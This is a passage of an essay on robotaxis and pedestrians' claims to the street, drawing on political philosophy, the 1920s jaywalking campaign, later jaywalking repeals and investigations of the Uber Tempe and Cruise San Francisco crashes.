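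In *Why Egalitarian Philosophers (and the Rest of Us) Should Be More Concerned*, Daniel Guillery (2025), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, extends the worry to people who do have homes. He points out that roads are mostly the gaps between buildings and fenced land. Cars and trains make it easier to move about, but roads are nearly the only space left in which to move at all. Because enclosure pushes everybody into that space, people can't avoid having a relationship with each other there, and they must either settle the rules of the road together or force them on one another.

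Guillery draws on relational egalitarianism, the idea that what matters about equality is whether people relate to each other as equals or as superior and inferior. A road system can marginalise some people because a small, unaccountable group makes its rules, because its design gets some people to work and to their friends far more easily than others, or because it is too dangerous for them to use. In London, people from the most deprived 30% of areas run nearly twice the risk of becoming road casualties as people from the least deprived 30%, wherever in the city they travel.

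Guillery thinks that gap is more than a harm to weigh against the benefits of traffic, because publicly accessible roads are what make it justifiable to fence off the rest of the land. According to the abstract of his longer paper on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, certain inequalities in the roads are objectionable in themselves, though other considerations might still outweigh them. The London figures don't show why the gap exists, so we can't use them to predict what a robotaxi fleet would do to it. Careful cars might narrow it, but a fleet that picked up passengers in rich districts and sent its empty cars through poor ones might widen it. A citywide crash rate would not show either effect.

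### Three visions of a street

These arguments explain why there must be public space, but people who accept them still disagree about what it is for. In *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space* (2020), the Canadian law professor Kristen Thomasen finds three visions of public space in Canadian court cases and legal writing. She defines public space as any space from which no private owner has a legal right to exclude people. How public it is in practice also depends on its physical form and on the rules about what people may do there. Rules about robots can therefore make a street less public even if its ownership doesn't change.

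An example shows the differences. Some children are playing football in a side street while a few parents sit at the kerb, and an empty robotaxi turns in on its way to a pick-up.

In the first vision, the street is a communal square where different people meet by chance and may make each other uncomfortable, and the law should interfere with them as little as possible. Thomasen's example is a 400-pound security robot that an animal charity in San Francisco used to discourage homeless people from camping near its building. After a public outcry, the city ordered the charity to keep the robot off the pavement or pay $1,000 a day. Someone with this vision would expect the robotaxi to wait for the game to stop, or go round.

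The second vision is of an orderly square. The American property scholar Robert Ellickson argues that a space is truly public only if it is orderly enough for most people to want to come. In 2011 a Toronto judge applied much the same idea to an Occupy protest camp in a park, finding that the protesters were keeping out neighbours who wanted to walk their dogs or play frisbee. Under this vision, the majority decides whether robotaxis are welcome. If most residents like the football, the city could close the street to through traffic in the evenings. If most prefer quick rides, the children have to move, and perhaps people who enjoy stepping in front of the cars to make them stop do too.

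In the third vision, the street is state property, which officials manage for a purpose they have chosen. When anti-poverty groups challenged Vancouver's limits on begging, the city replied that the main purpose of a pavement was orderly circulation, and the court agreed. Thomasen expects such officials to welcome AVs as an efficient use of the road, even if they somewhat hinder cycling, protest and people who cross unexpectedly. These officials would see children in the street as an obstruction. To be consistent, they would also have to count a stalled robotaxi as one, and they would have reason to limit empty cars wherever they lengthened traffic queues.

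The third vision comes closest to how most American streets work now. *Whose streets* (Savitzky, 2022) describes how mass motoring led most people to see streets as channels for traffic, which is why protesters who walk onto a highway cause such outrage. Some drivers have accelerated through them. A car that reliably stopped for people would remove that threat, an advantage for anyone who holds the communal vision. But its operator might ask the police to clear the road sooner.

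Thomasen argues that lawmakers should never put a robot's entry into public space ahead of people's access to it, so a robot that can operate only under a law that keeps people out should not be allowed in. Thomasen also argues that when a robot makes a space easier to use, lawmakers should avoid rules that give the benefit to some people and deny it to others. In 2016, for example, the American aviation regulator stopped the public from flying drones over the pipeline protests at Standing Rock, where a drone had filmed alleged police violence. The police could still fly theirs, and only one journalist obtained an exemption.

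Much of Thomasen's evidence for the principle about access comes from delivery robots on pavements. They get stuck, stop suddenly and can't open doors, so passers-by who gain nothing from them have to help or make way. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described an encounter with one as life-threatening. Thomasen fears that cities will ban loitering to keep the robots moving, which is close to what Waldron feared.

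"Never" is too strong for a robotaxi carrying a passenger, because the passenger is also using the street. When that car and a pedestrian get in each other's way, two people's uses conflict, and the principle doesn't determine who should yield. It applies much better to the empty car in the side street, where yielding would only make someone's pick-up a minute late.

### Politics rather than ethics

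Even people who share one vision of the street have to decide how large a gap in traffic a car needs before it turns. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, discusses the American left turn across oncoming traffic in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020). The risk of one driver's turn is negligible, but a company that programs a whole fleet is in effect choosing a number of injuries. As an invented example, if each turn has a one in ten million chance of injuring someone and the fleet makes 50,000 turns a day, the company should expect nearly two injuries a year. Going round the block instead would prevent most of these but make every trip longer. Himmelreich sees the same trade-off where cars approach a crossing with poor visibility or take a short cut past a school.

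He doesn't think moral theory can settle how much safety to give up for speed. It is an open question which theory is right, and people should be free to act on their own beliefs even when they are mistaken. Studying how people drive now won't settle this trade-off either, because drivers' readiness to yield at a crossing can vary with the pedestrian's race, age and gender, and nobody should build that into a car. Surveys can measure disagreement about the trade-off without showing how to resolve it.

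Himmelreich adds three concerns from political philosophy. The first is reasonable pluralism, the idea that people with different lives often disagree for good reasons. A parent who lives by a school and a nurse on her way to a night shift may reasonably weigh speed against safety differently. The second is individual agency. A policy can be right and still leave people too little room to decide for themselves. The third is legitimate authority, which concerns who makes a decision and how. Even if everybody agreed that eating meat was wrong, he writes, a private company might have no authority to regulate it.

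Legitimate authority matters most to pedestrians. A company that chooses how long its cars wait at a crossing sets a rule for everyone who crosses there, most of whom have no contract with it. Himmelreich wants companies to democratize decisions that affect people's liberty, safety or opportunities, whether through regulation, participation by those affected or public deliberation. He also suggests letting passengers choose some driving settings. This is harmless if they are choosing a smoother ride, but letting them choose how close the car passes to a cyclist takes away some of the cyclist's say.

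Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, think Himmelreich is right about the politics but wrong to still call it ethics. For them, a moral question is about what I should do, treating other people's interests as ends in themselves, while a political question is about what we should do, given our community's ends and means. Suppose a passenger who is late for a meeting offers to pay for a car that skips some of its safety precautions. Whether she ought to pay is a moral question, but whether anyone may sell her that option is a political one.

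Much of the early writing on driverless cars dealt with dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must choose whom to kill. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reply that the car doesn't choose, since it isn't a moral agent and can only respond as its makers trained it. The engineers aren't in the position of a frightened driver with her family on board either. Philosophers don't agree on a moral theory the engineers could use, and asking the public shows only what most people think. Parliaments ordinarily decide what to do when people disagree.

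They argue that a parliament may require the software in driverless cars to protect pedestrians first in most circumstances, because pedestrians are the weaker side. In their view, buyers and riders should not choose between more and less selfish algorithms, and all the driverless cars in a territory should count as one fleet under common rules, whichever company owns them. To find out what the public wants, they prefer consensus conferences to polls on crash scenarios. In these conferences, citizens discuss a question with experts and consider the common good.

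Their case for treating the software as public business is convincing, even if the line between ethics and politics is less sharp than they think. Their standard for judging the result is weaker. They think good politics serves whatever ends a community has, in the order it ranks them, and they accept that a community could rank individual freedom far above safety, as some do with guns. By that standard, a town that cared much more about quick journeys than about people crossing the road could have good driverless-car laws even if those laws led to many pedestrian deaths. Critics could still call the laws immoral, but an outvoted pedestrian also needs a political objection. She has one if there are limits on what a majority may do to its fellow citizens.

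### What equal citizenship asks of a street

Mullen, Tight and colleagues (2014), in *Knowing their place on the roads*, come closest to applying such limits to people on foot and on bicycles. They start from the idea that public policy should show equal concern for each person. They borrow a case from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a parent has one dose of medicine left for two children with the same disease, one dying and the other only uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would treat the children equally, but treating them as equals means taking account of how much each needs the drug.

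Mullen and colleagues derive two priorities for transport, neither of which takes precedence. Governments should keep deaths as low as they can without leaving some groups at much greater risk than others, and they should make sure everyone has some means of travel. Safety can't take precedence because a town that stopped all its traffic would prevent every crash but leave some people unable to reach a hospital. No one has a right to a particular kind of vehicle, and a government may restrict one that prevents other people from getting about.

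Together with Ripstein, Waldron, Guillery and Himmelreich, this gives a workable account of what equal citizens can ask of a street. "Citizen" has to cover everyone who may be there, including children, visitors and residents who cannot vote.

Pedestrians can ask for free use of the streets, without having to pay a fee, get a company's permission or carry a beacon. Free use also requires safety, because a road that people are afraid to cross is not open to them. It doesn't mean that anyone may block traffic for as long as they like, since drivers and passengers are citizens too. People can also be excluded without any rule. Wolff and de-Shalit (2023), in *A Critical Literature Review*, mention a woman in Berlin who stays away from fashionable districts because she would feel unwelcome there. To find out whether its streets are still in free use, a city would have to ask about the people who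 have stopped coming.

They can also ask for a share in making the rules, directly or through representatives they can vote out, and for a chance to change those rules after seeing how a fleet behaves. Free use of the street limits what they may decide, however, because otherwise a majority of riders could ban playing football or standing on the corner, as the orderly vision would allow.

Citizens can also ask for someone who answers for harm. Among equals, a person who injures or obstructs another owes an explanation and must put things right. If a robotaxi stops late at night across the dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs to get home, she needs to reach someone at once who can move the car. If she gets hurt, she needs to know whom to blame and where to send the claim. She should not have to work out whether the sensor supplier, the software team or the fleet operator made the mistake.

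### What driverlessness adds to ordinary traffic

An obvious objection is that human-driven cars have failed this test badly for a century. Pedestrians wait for them, and jaywalking laws, which the car lobby promoted, punish those who don't. Nobody consulted pedestrians about any of this. If robotaxis turn out to be more careful than the average driver, a city that holds only robotaxis to the standard of equal citizenship will favor the more dangerous cars over the safer ones. Much of this objection is right. It is fair to compare a street that has a robotaxi fleet with the same street without the fleet, rather than with an imaginary street without cars. A city should also be willing to hold human drivers to whatever rules it thinks pedestrians are owed.

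The rules of an ordinary street emerge from thousands of drivers, who each decide how long to wait at a crossing. In a robotaxi fleet, one company decides for every car and can change that decision overnight. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues make this point about scale, and it is the best reason for thinking that driverless cars bring something new. A company could cut the waiting time by half a second across a whole city without anybody noticing. A city with the legal power to do so could also order every car to wait half a second longer, which no city has ever been able to do with human drivers.

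Driverless cars also remove the driver from the street. A pedestrian can catch a driver's eye, swear at him, or ask him to back up for an ambulance. The driver usually walks too, and he may live nearby. Wolff and de-Shalit recall the American writer Jane Jacobs's argument that busy, mixed streets feel safe because people there know each other by sight and notice when something is wrong. A fleet's cameras record a street, but they don't replace a neighbour who would knock on the door. Losing the driver probably matters less on a main road full of strangers than in a side street.

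Driving takes a person's time, which limits how many people will circle a block for an hour. Driverless cars remove that limit, so a company can keep them moving between fares whenever that costs less than parking them. More cars on the street can leave pedestrians less room, even if none of the cars ever hits anyone.

### The claims of people who cannot drive

Blind people, many disabled people and some older people can't drive, and for them a robotaxi may be the first car they can use alone. Thomasen accepts that AVs could give disabled people new ways to travel, with more autonomy and dignity. Their claim to this kind of travel is a claim to equal citizenship, in the same terms that Ripstein uses for Anna. A blind woman whose only way across town is a lift from her brother has a legal right to use the road, but in practice he decides whether she can visit a friend. Mullen and colleagues'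 second priority, some means of travel for everyone, also supports her claim. Because that priority ranks equally with safety, a city can't dismiss her claim by pointing to a small extra risk for pedestrians.

Her claim to usable transport is strong, but a robotaxi company meets it only for people who can use its service. A man whose powered wheelchair won't fit in the car, someone who can't afford the fare, and someone who lives a street beyond the service area get no benefit, yet they have more cars to cross in front of. Thomasen's second principle addresses this directly. It suggests that a city or state should make accessible vehicles, telephone booking and fair coverage of poorer districts conditions of the permit.

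Thomasen also considers robots that help some people into a space while crowding others out. She would ask why the space was so hard to use in the first place, and she would accept a compromise, preferably a temporary one, that did not excuse the government from fixing the cause. With robotaxis, the cause is often a bus service that is infrequent or has no ramp. She is right that the government should fix it, but waiting is easier for people who can drive. If better buses are ten years away, refusing the cars until then keeps people who can't drive at home for ten years, and a policy that treats them as equals would have to count that as a harm. Careless cars could also seriously harm the same people. A blind woman who takes a robotaxi to the shops still has to cross the car park, where she can't see whether another robotaxi has stopped for her.

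### The freedom to travel and trade

The companies and their customers can also appeal to Ripstein's argument. He justifies public roads as a way for willing people to make arrangements without a third party's permission, as a rider and a taxi company do. If residents vote to keep robotaxis out, they decide whether the rider may deal with the company, which looks very like the neighbour refusing to let Anna cross his land. A liberal state can't treat such a restriction lightly. Himmelreich's concern for individual agency and the idea of reasonable pluralism also support this view, because some people value a quick ride home as much as others value a quiet street.

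But the car also passes close to other people, who bear part of the risk. In *Mobility freedoms*, a study of how people argue about freedom in urban transport, Schwanen, Hopkins and Loader (2026) interpret many limits on city driving as applications of Mill's harm principle, which Ratoff also uses to defend human drivers. They also use a distinction between personal and sovereignal freedom that the sociologist Orlando Patterson traces to ancient Greece and Rome. Personal freedom is doing as one pleases without compromising other people's ability to do the same, while sovereignal freedom is doing as one pleases whatever others want. A company that runs its cars under common rules is exercising personal freedom, but one that insists it may use the road on any terms it likes because the road is public is asking for sovereignal freedom. Thomasen urges lawmakers to reject that argument.

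Rules about how a vehicle may use the road also differ from rules about whom a person may deal with. Neither a speed limit nor a limit on empty cars in side streets stops the rider from hiring a taxi. Even a ban on driverless cars leaves her buses and ordinary cabs, if she can use them, whereas Anna had no way out.

The objection does succeed against a ban based only on dislike of how a car looks with nobody in it. Suppose a fleet had injured fewer pedestrians than the cars it replaced, gave way to people in the road, could carry wheelchair users and had staff who answered the phone when something went wrong. Residents who still wanted to ban it would need a reason their neighbours could accept as fair, such as too many cars in narrow streets.

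## How cars took over the street

Motor cars entered city streets in the 1890s without the agreement of the people walking there, as driverless cars have now. By 1930, pedestrians in American cities had lost most of their claim to the roadway. Some of the arguments from that time have come back in the debate over driverless cars.

Cars were killing pedestrians by the 1890s. In August 1896 a car giving demonstration rides at the Crystal Palace in London killed Bridget Driscoll, usually counted as the first pedestrian in Britain to die this way. In September 1899 an electric taxi in New York killed Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar. The historian Peter Norton estimates in *Street Rivals* (2007) that traffic killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

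### What streets were for around 1920

Most people blamed the drivers. Cartoonists drew the car as the Grim Reaper, bereaved parents dedicated monuments to dead children, and pedestrians called fast drivers "joy riders" and "speed maniacs". They thought of the street as a place for walking, selling and playing, where a driver was welcome if he did not endanger or obstruct anyone else.

The law mostly favored pedestrians. Under the common law, the rules that judges had built up case by case, people on foot had the same right to every part of the roadway as people in vehicles. An Illinois court struck down a city's rule that pedestrians must cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert complained in 1923 that juries almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt. Speed limits were also very low. In 1906 the median state limit for cities was ten miles an hour, though police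 could hardly enforce it.

Some people therefore wanted machinery to limit drivers' speed. In 1923, 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it, by seven to one according to a local headline. The petition still frightened people in the industry, who called themselves "motordom". They concluded that cars would have no future in cities unless people changed their minds about who belonged in the street.

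### The campaign against the "jaywalker"

The word "jaywalking" appears to come from Kansas, according to Merriam-Webster's *Why Jaywalking is Called Jaywalking*. A "jay" was a country fool who didn't know how to behave in a city. The auto industry did not invent the word, and the first enforced law against jaywalking came before the industry's national campaign. KCUR's *Kansas City invented the crime of 'jaywalking'* (2026) recounts that Kansas City, Missouri, banned crossing outside crosswalks in 1911 and arrested Samuel Hebel for it the following January. Some women hit police officers with their parasols, and the police eased enforcement.

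In the 1920s motordom took up the word "jaywalking" and spread it. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they had been jaywalking. At a New York safety parade, a clown let a slow Model T run into him repeatedly while the crowd laughed. In 1925 Detroit schools gathered 1,300 children to watch the trial of a twelve-year-old accused of jaywalking, and a jury of pupils sentenced him to a week of washing blackboards.

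The industry also changed how newspapers reported crashes. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the large manufacturers, sent newspapers accident forms to fill in, decided from the completed forms who was to blame, and sent back statistics. George Graham, who ran the scheme, had announced before any forms came back that pedestrians were mostly at fault. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents. Norton's search of five big newspapers found "jaywalker" and related words 124 times in 1924, compared with 119 times in all the years up to 1922.

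### Los Angeles, 1925

Paul Hoffman, who owned the country's biggest Studebaker dealership, chaired the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, which was a private club of businessmen despite its name. In 1924 it hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old doctoral student at Harvard, to write a traffic ordinance. Hoffman said he wanted the ordinance in order to sell more cars, according to Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don't Walk* (2025). The city council passed it over the mayor's veto, and it took effect on January 24, 1925.

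Pedestrians downtown now had to keep to the crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to make drivers stop. The local automobile club persuaded the city to start with publicity instead of fines, so police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let bystanders laugh at them. Because police made few arrests, judges had little chance to strike the rules down.

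The ordinance shifted legal duty as well as blame onto pedestrians. A driver who hit a woman in the middle of the block could now argue that she shouldn't have been there, whereas before she had as much right to the spot as he had. Most American states at the time also refused compensation to anyone whose own carelessness had contributed to an injury, so a pedestrian who broke a crossing rule could lose her whole claim. Norton told KCUR that liability had already been a motive in Kansas City, where motor clubs disliked seeing drivers held responsible every time.

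The Los Angeles rules then became the basis of a national model ordinance in 1927–28, backed by the US Commerce Department. By late 1930, 23 cities outside California had adopted all or part of it, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had made versions of it state law (Hill 2025, in *Walk*, from an interview with Norton). The model left out pedestrians' right to stop traffic by raising a hand.

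### How good the evidence is

Norton works from newspapers, letters to editors, trade journals, court rulings and the proceedings of safety conferences. These sources are strong evidence of what the industry intended, because its leaders explained their plans to one another in speeches and in print. They are weaker evidence of what most people wanted, because angry people write more letters than contented ones.

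Other historians explain the change differently. Scott Bottles concluded from a study of Los Angeles that the public chose the car over mass transit, and John Rae wrote of an American "love affair" with the car. Clay McShane puts more of the responsibility on city planners who wanted to rebuild cities around cars. Norton replies that most of this work is about cars and streetcars and misses the earlier fight between drivers and pedestrians. But electric streetcars were already endangering pedestrians before 1900.

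The Cincinnati vote is the hardest fact to reconcile with Norton's account. He told Hill that Americans welcomed cars but never chose to depend on them, yet in the one city where they could vote on slowing cars down, most voters refused. The measure's opponents had far more money, and people could vote against a speed governor without wanting to give up the street. But the car also had wide popular support, so it is hard to say how much the campaign achieved by itself.

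### Partial reversals

The Netherlands went furthest in giving streets back to pedestrians. In 1971 traffic killed more than 3,000 people, over 400 of them children, and parents organised protests. Delft had begun rebuilding residential streets as shared space, and in 1976 national law gave these streets, called *woonerven*, their own rules. People may walk and children may play across the full width of the street, drivers must go at walking pace, and pedestrians may not obstruct them needlessly. Norton says that between 1970 and 1990 the Dutch ended or reversed drivers' priority on a very large share of their streets.

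In October 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. Under its ethical rule, no other benefit, such as faster journeys, can make those deaths acceptable. Road users must still obey the law, but the policy also made the people who design and run the roads responsible for preventing deaths when someone breaks it. Where cars and pedestrians mix, this means limiting speeds to about 30 km/h, because most pedestrians survive being hit at that speed.

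Under Vision Zero, Sweden aimed to halve its road deaths by 2007 and missed badly. Deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to fewer than 230 in 2023, but they also fell in countries without the policy. Applied to robotaxis, the policy would still allow a fleet that occasionally killed someone, since human drivers kill people too. But the operator could not excuse a pedestrian's death by citing a good average safety record. It would have to find out what went wrong and fix it, even if the pedestrian had crossed in the wrong place.

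American governments have mostly changed what the police may do about jaywalking. Virginia made it a secondary offence in early 2021, so officers can't stop someone for it alone. In May 2021 Kansas City became the first major American city to repeal its jaywalking ordinance. Court records had shown that Black residents, less than 30% of the population, received 65% of the roughly 123 jaywalking tickets written from 2018 to 2020, according to KCUR's *Free to jaywalk* (2026). Nevada followed in June 2021, and California in October 2022 with a law that lets police stop a pedestrian only when there is an immediate danger of collision. Denver relaxed its rules in January 2023.

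New York City legalised crossing outside crosswalks and against the light in October 2024. Streetsblog NYC's *Modified 'Jaywalking' Repeal Passes Council* (2024) reported that the council had delayed its vote by two weeks because campaigners thought the bill put too much blame on pedestrians. ABC News' *Crossing against the light?* reported a mayoral spokesperson's statement that people might still be liable in civil actions for accidents they caused by jaywalking. The repeals therefore undo less than they seem to, since the motor clubs of 1911 cared most about who paid after a crash. The old rules may still count against a pedestrian whom a robotaxi hits in mid-block.

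### Asking pedestrians to adapt again

In 2018, a few months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Andrew Ng asked people to be "lawful" and "considerate" around self-driving cars. He told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that people have always adjusted to new transport, and that they learned not to stand on railway tracks and to drive carefully near school buses. *Self-driving cars are here*, his post about the launch of a service in Frisco, Texas, by Drive.ai, a company his wife had co-founded, gave the operator most of the responsibility. It called for bright orange cars, outside screens to replace eye contact, fixed operating areas and public education, as well as considerate bystanders. Ng also admitted in the post that no company could yet read a construction worker's hand gestures reliably.

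The engineering case for such measures is reasonable. Software can more easily identify people at a crosswalk, where the markings and lights provide context. A cyclist's radio signal can also reach a car whose view of her is blocked by a van. Anthony Rowe, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, built a bicycle fitted with instruments to help cars predict its movements. Streetsblog California's *Self-Driving Cars Should Accommodate People, Not the Other Way Around* (2017) quotes him as saying he would not be happy to ride it every day, though he hoped a phone would eventually do the instruments' job.

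A car that reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 15 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a child runs out from behind a van ten metres ahead, the car will hit her even with perfect software, unless it has already detected her, for example through a beacon. From 30 km/h the car needs only about six metres, so slowing down near parked vans protects her without a beacon, and the burden falls on the passengers and the company. Borenstein and colleagues add that a beacon might give people a false sense of security, because a car that detects them may still lack time to stop.

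Borenstein and colleagues write that separate lanes or routes would also make AVs easier to predict but would be expensive to build. They could also weaken pedestrians' claim to the street. In the 1920s, Los Angeles voters paid for pedestrian tunnels near schools. The tunnels kept children safe and helped traffic move faster, but Norton thinks they also taught people that pedestrians didn't belong in the street.

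The people Ng wanted to train were not the companies' customers, and Rodney Brooks mocked his request. He wrote that if governments can change everyone's behaviour by asking, they should start by asking people to stop driving drunk. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he also pointed out that driverless trains generally run behind glass walls and platform doors, because operators don't trust people to stay off the track.

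Ng was right that people adapt, and walking habits did change in the 1920s. But Norton's history undermines the comparison with railways, because pedestrians adapted after the car lobby had spent years, and a great deal of money, persuading them that the danger was their own fault. Norton told the Los Angeles Times that carmakers had lobbied for jaywalking laws largely to prevent strict speed limits.

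In 2018 Uber and Waymo both said they aimed to build cars for the world as it was, and Waymo has largely done so. Its cars run on streets where nobody carries a beacon, and its reported record with pedestrians removes most of the safety argument for training bystanders. But Waymo's November recall over police hand signals shows that the weakness Ng admitted has not been fully fixed.

### How far the comparison goes

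Street rules have tended to reflect the interests of groups organised enough to write them. The repeals fit this pattern, as pedestrians have won when they had an organisation and a specific rule to attack. BikeWalkKC, a campaign group, found the Kansas City ordinance, pushed for the court data and then published a guide that campaigners used in Denver and New York. Dutch parents did much the same in the 1970s.

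This history does not show that robotaxis will push people out of the street again. Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident* suggests that the driverless era could be far less disruptive and bloody, and the early figures support that. Cars in the 1920s were worth buying because they were fast, and that speed made them incompatible with children playing in the road. A robotaxi earns money by operating without a driver, and it can do that without going faster than the traffic around it.

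The operator of a driverless car loses money whenever people hold it up, however. If pedestrians learn that the cars always stop and start stepping out in front of them, companies will have a reason to ask for barriers or stricter crossing rules, and they are fewer, richer and better placed to lobby than motordom was. A city could also use the cars' reliable stopping to help pedestrians, because software could obey a raised hand every time. Pedestrians had the right to stop a car this way in 1925, but it was useless because, as the Los Angeles Times put it, "no pedestrian believed" that drivers would obey.

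## Investigations of single crashes

On March 18, 2018, a car that Uber was testing on public roads killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software did not account for such pedestrians, whom the car industry called jaywalkers in the 1920s. Investigations of single crashes like hers are the best evidence of how AVs come to injure pedestrians and how their operators behave afterwards.

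### How the software lost track of Elaine Herzberg

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, sat at the wheel in case the system failed. The road was dry and had working street lights. Herzberg had left the central median and was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes.

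Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then predicted the object's path largely from that category. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It assumed no destination for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. Whenever an object's category changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started again.

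| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Category | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
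| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer round; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Pause ends; alert sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and because it kept discarding her earlier positions, it did not detect that she was walking across the road.

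Uber had built in the one-second pause deliberately because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the Volvo could manage on that road, the software waited a second for the danger to pass or for the safety driver to step in. It did not warn her that the second had begun. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, but it would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

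A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that full braking 1.2 seconds before impact, allowing a quarter of a second for the brakes to take hold, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20, which most pedestrians survive. Removing the pause alone would have achieved much less, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Predicting her path correctly would have made the most difference. If the software had done so 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classified her as a bicycle, the car could have stopped in time even within Uber's limits.

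The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, got similar results in track tests using a motorised dummy with a bicycle. Uber had both systems working together within nine months of the crash.

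Uber had reason to expect people to cross mid-block, but it had not prepared its software for them. It trained its safety drivers on a closed course to look out for such pedestrians, and the drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. The fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to intervene if the automated system failed. The NTSB found that she had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, while her phone streamed a television show. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages and the show was playing on a different phone, according to Newsday (2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

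Uber had made inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the drivers but rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. When Uber checked other drivers' footage, it caught 18 of them using phones. The division that ran the tests employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

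### Who took the blame in Arizona

The first public account blamed Herzberg. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that it would have been hard to avoid with either a computer or a human driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. In the car's video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. But investigators at the site at the same hour could see much better than the video suggested. An officer driving the same car slowly could make out a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote that the video probably did not show events accurately. Tempe's police eventually called the crash "entirely avoidable". An operator's video is often the first evidence the public sees, and in this case it made Herzberg seem more careless than she was and the car's driving seem better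 than it was.

The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors, and suggested that methamphetamine in her blood might have impaired her judgement. Impairment may explain why she crossed there, but the software would have lost track of a sober person in the same place just as easily. Arizona law required her to give way to traffic, and also required drivers to take care not to hit any pedestrian on the road.

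The median where she had crossed had decorative bricks that looked like a path, although signs told people to use the crosswalk, 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that were hard to walk on and added more signs. This probably made the spot safer, but it did so by keeping pedestrians away.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It blamed Uber's poor safety culture for the weak oversight that contributed to the crash, and criticised Arizona for having no process for approving such tests. That gap supports part of Maheshwari and Nyholm's argument that companies in Arizona could impose risks without justifying them to anyone. The state did not step in until eight days after Herzberg's death, when the governor suspended Uber's testing.

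Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so passed the case to Polk's office. Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but didn't explain why in her letter. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* (Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Her lawyer told the judge that once Uber had left her alone in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. Driverless cars have no one in Vasquez's position, so if prosecutors want to charge anyone after a crash, they have to consider the company.

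### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, at about 9:29 p.m., a woman stepped into a crosswalk against the signal in downtown San Francisco and paused in the road. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, and its driver fled. A driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was travelling in that lane. It hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. Then it set off again with the woman underneath, reached about 7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again.

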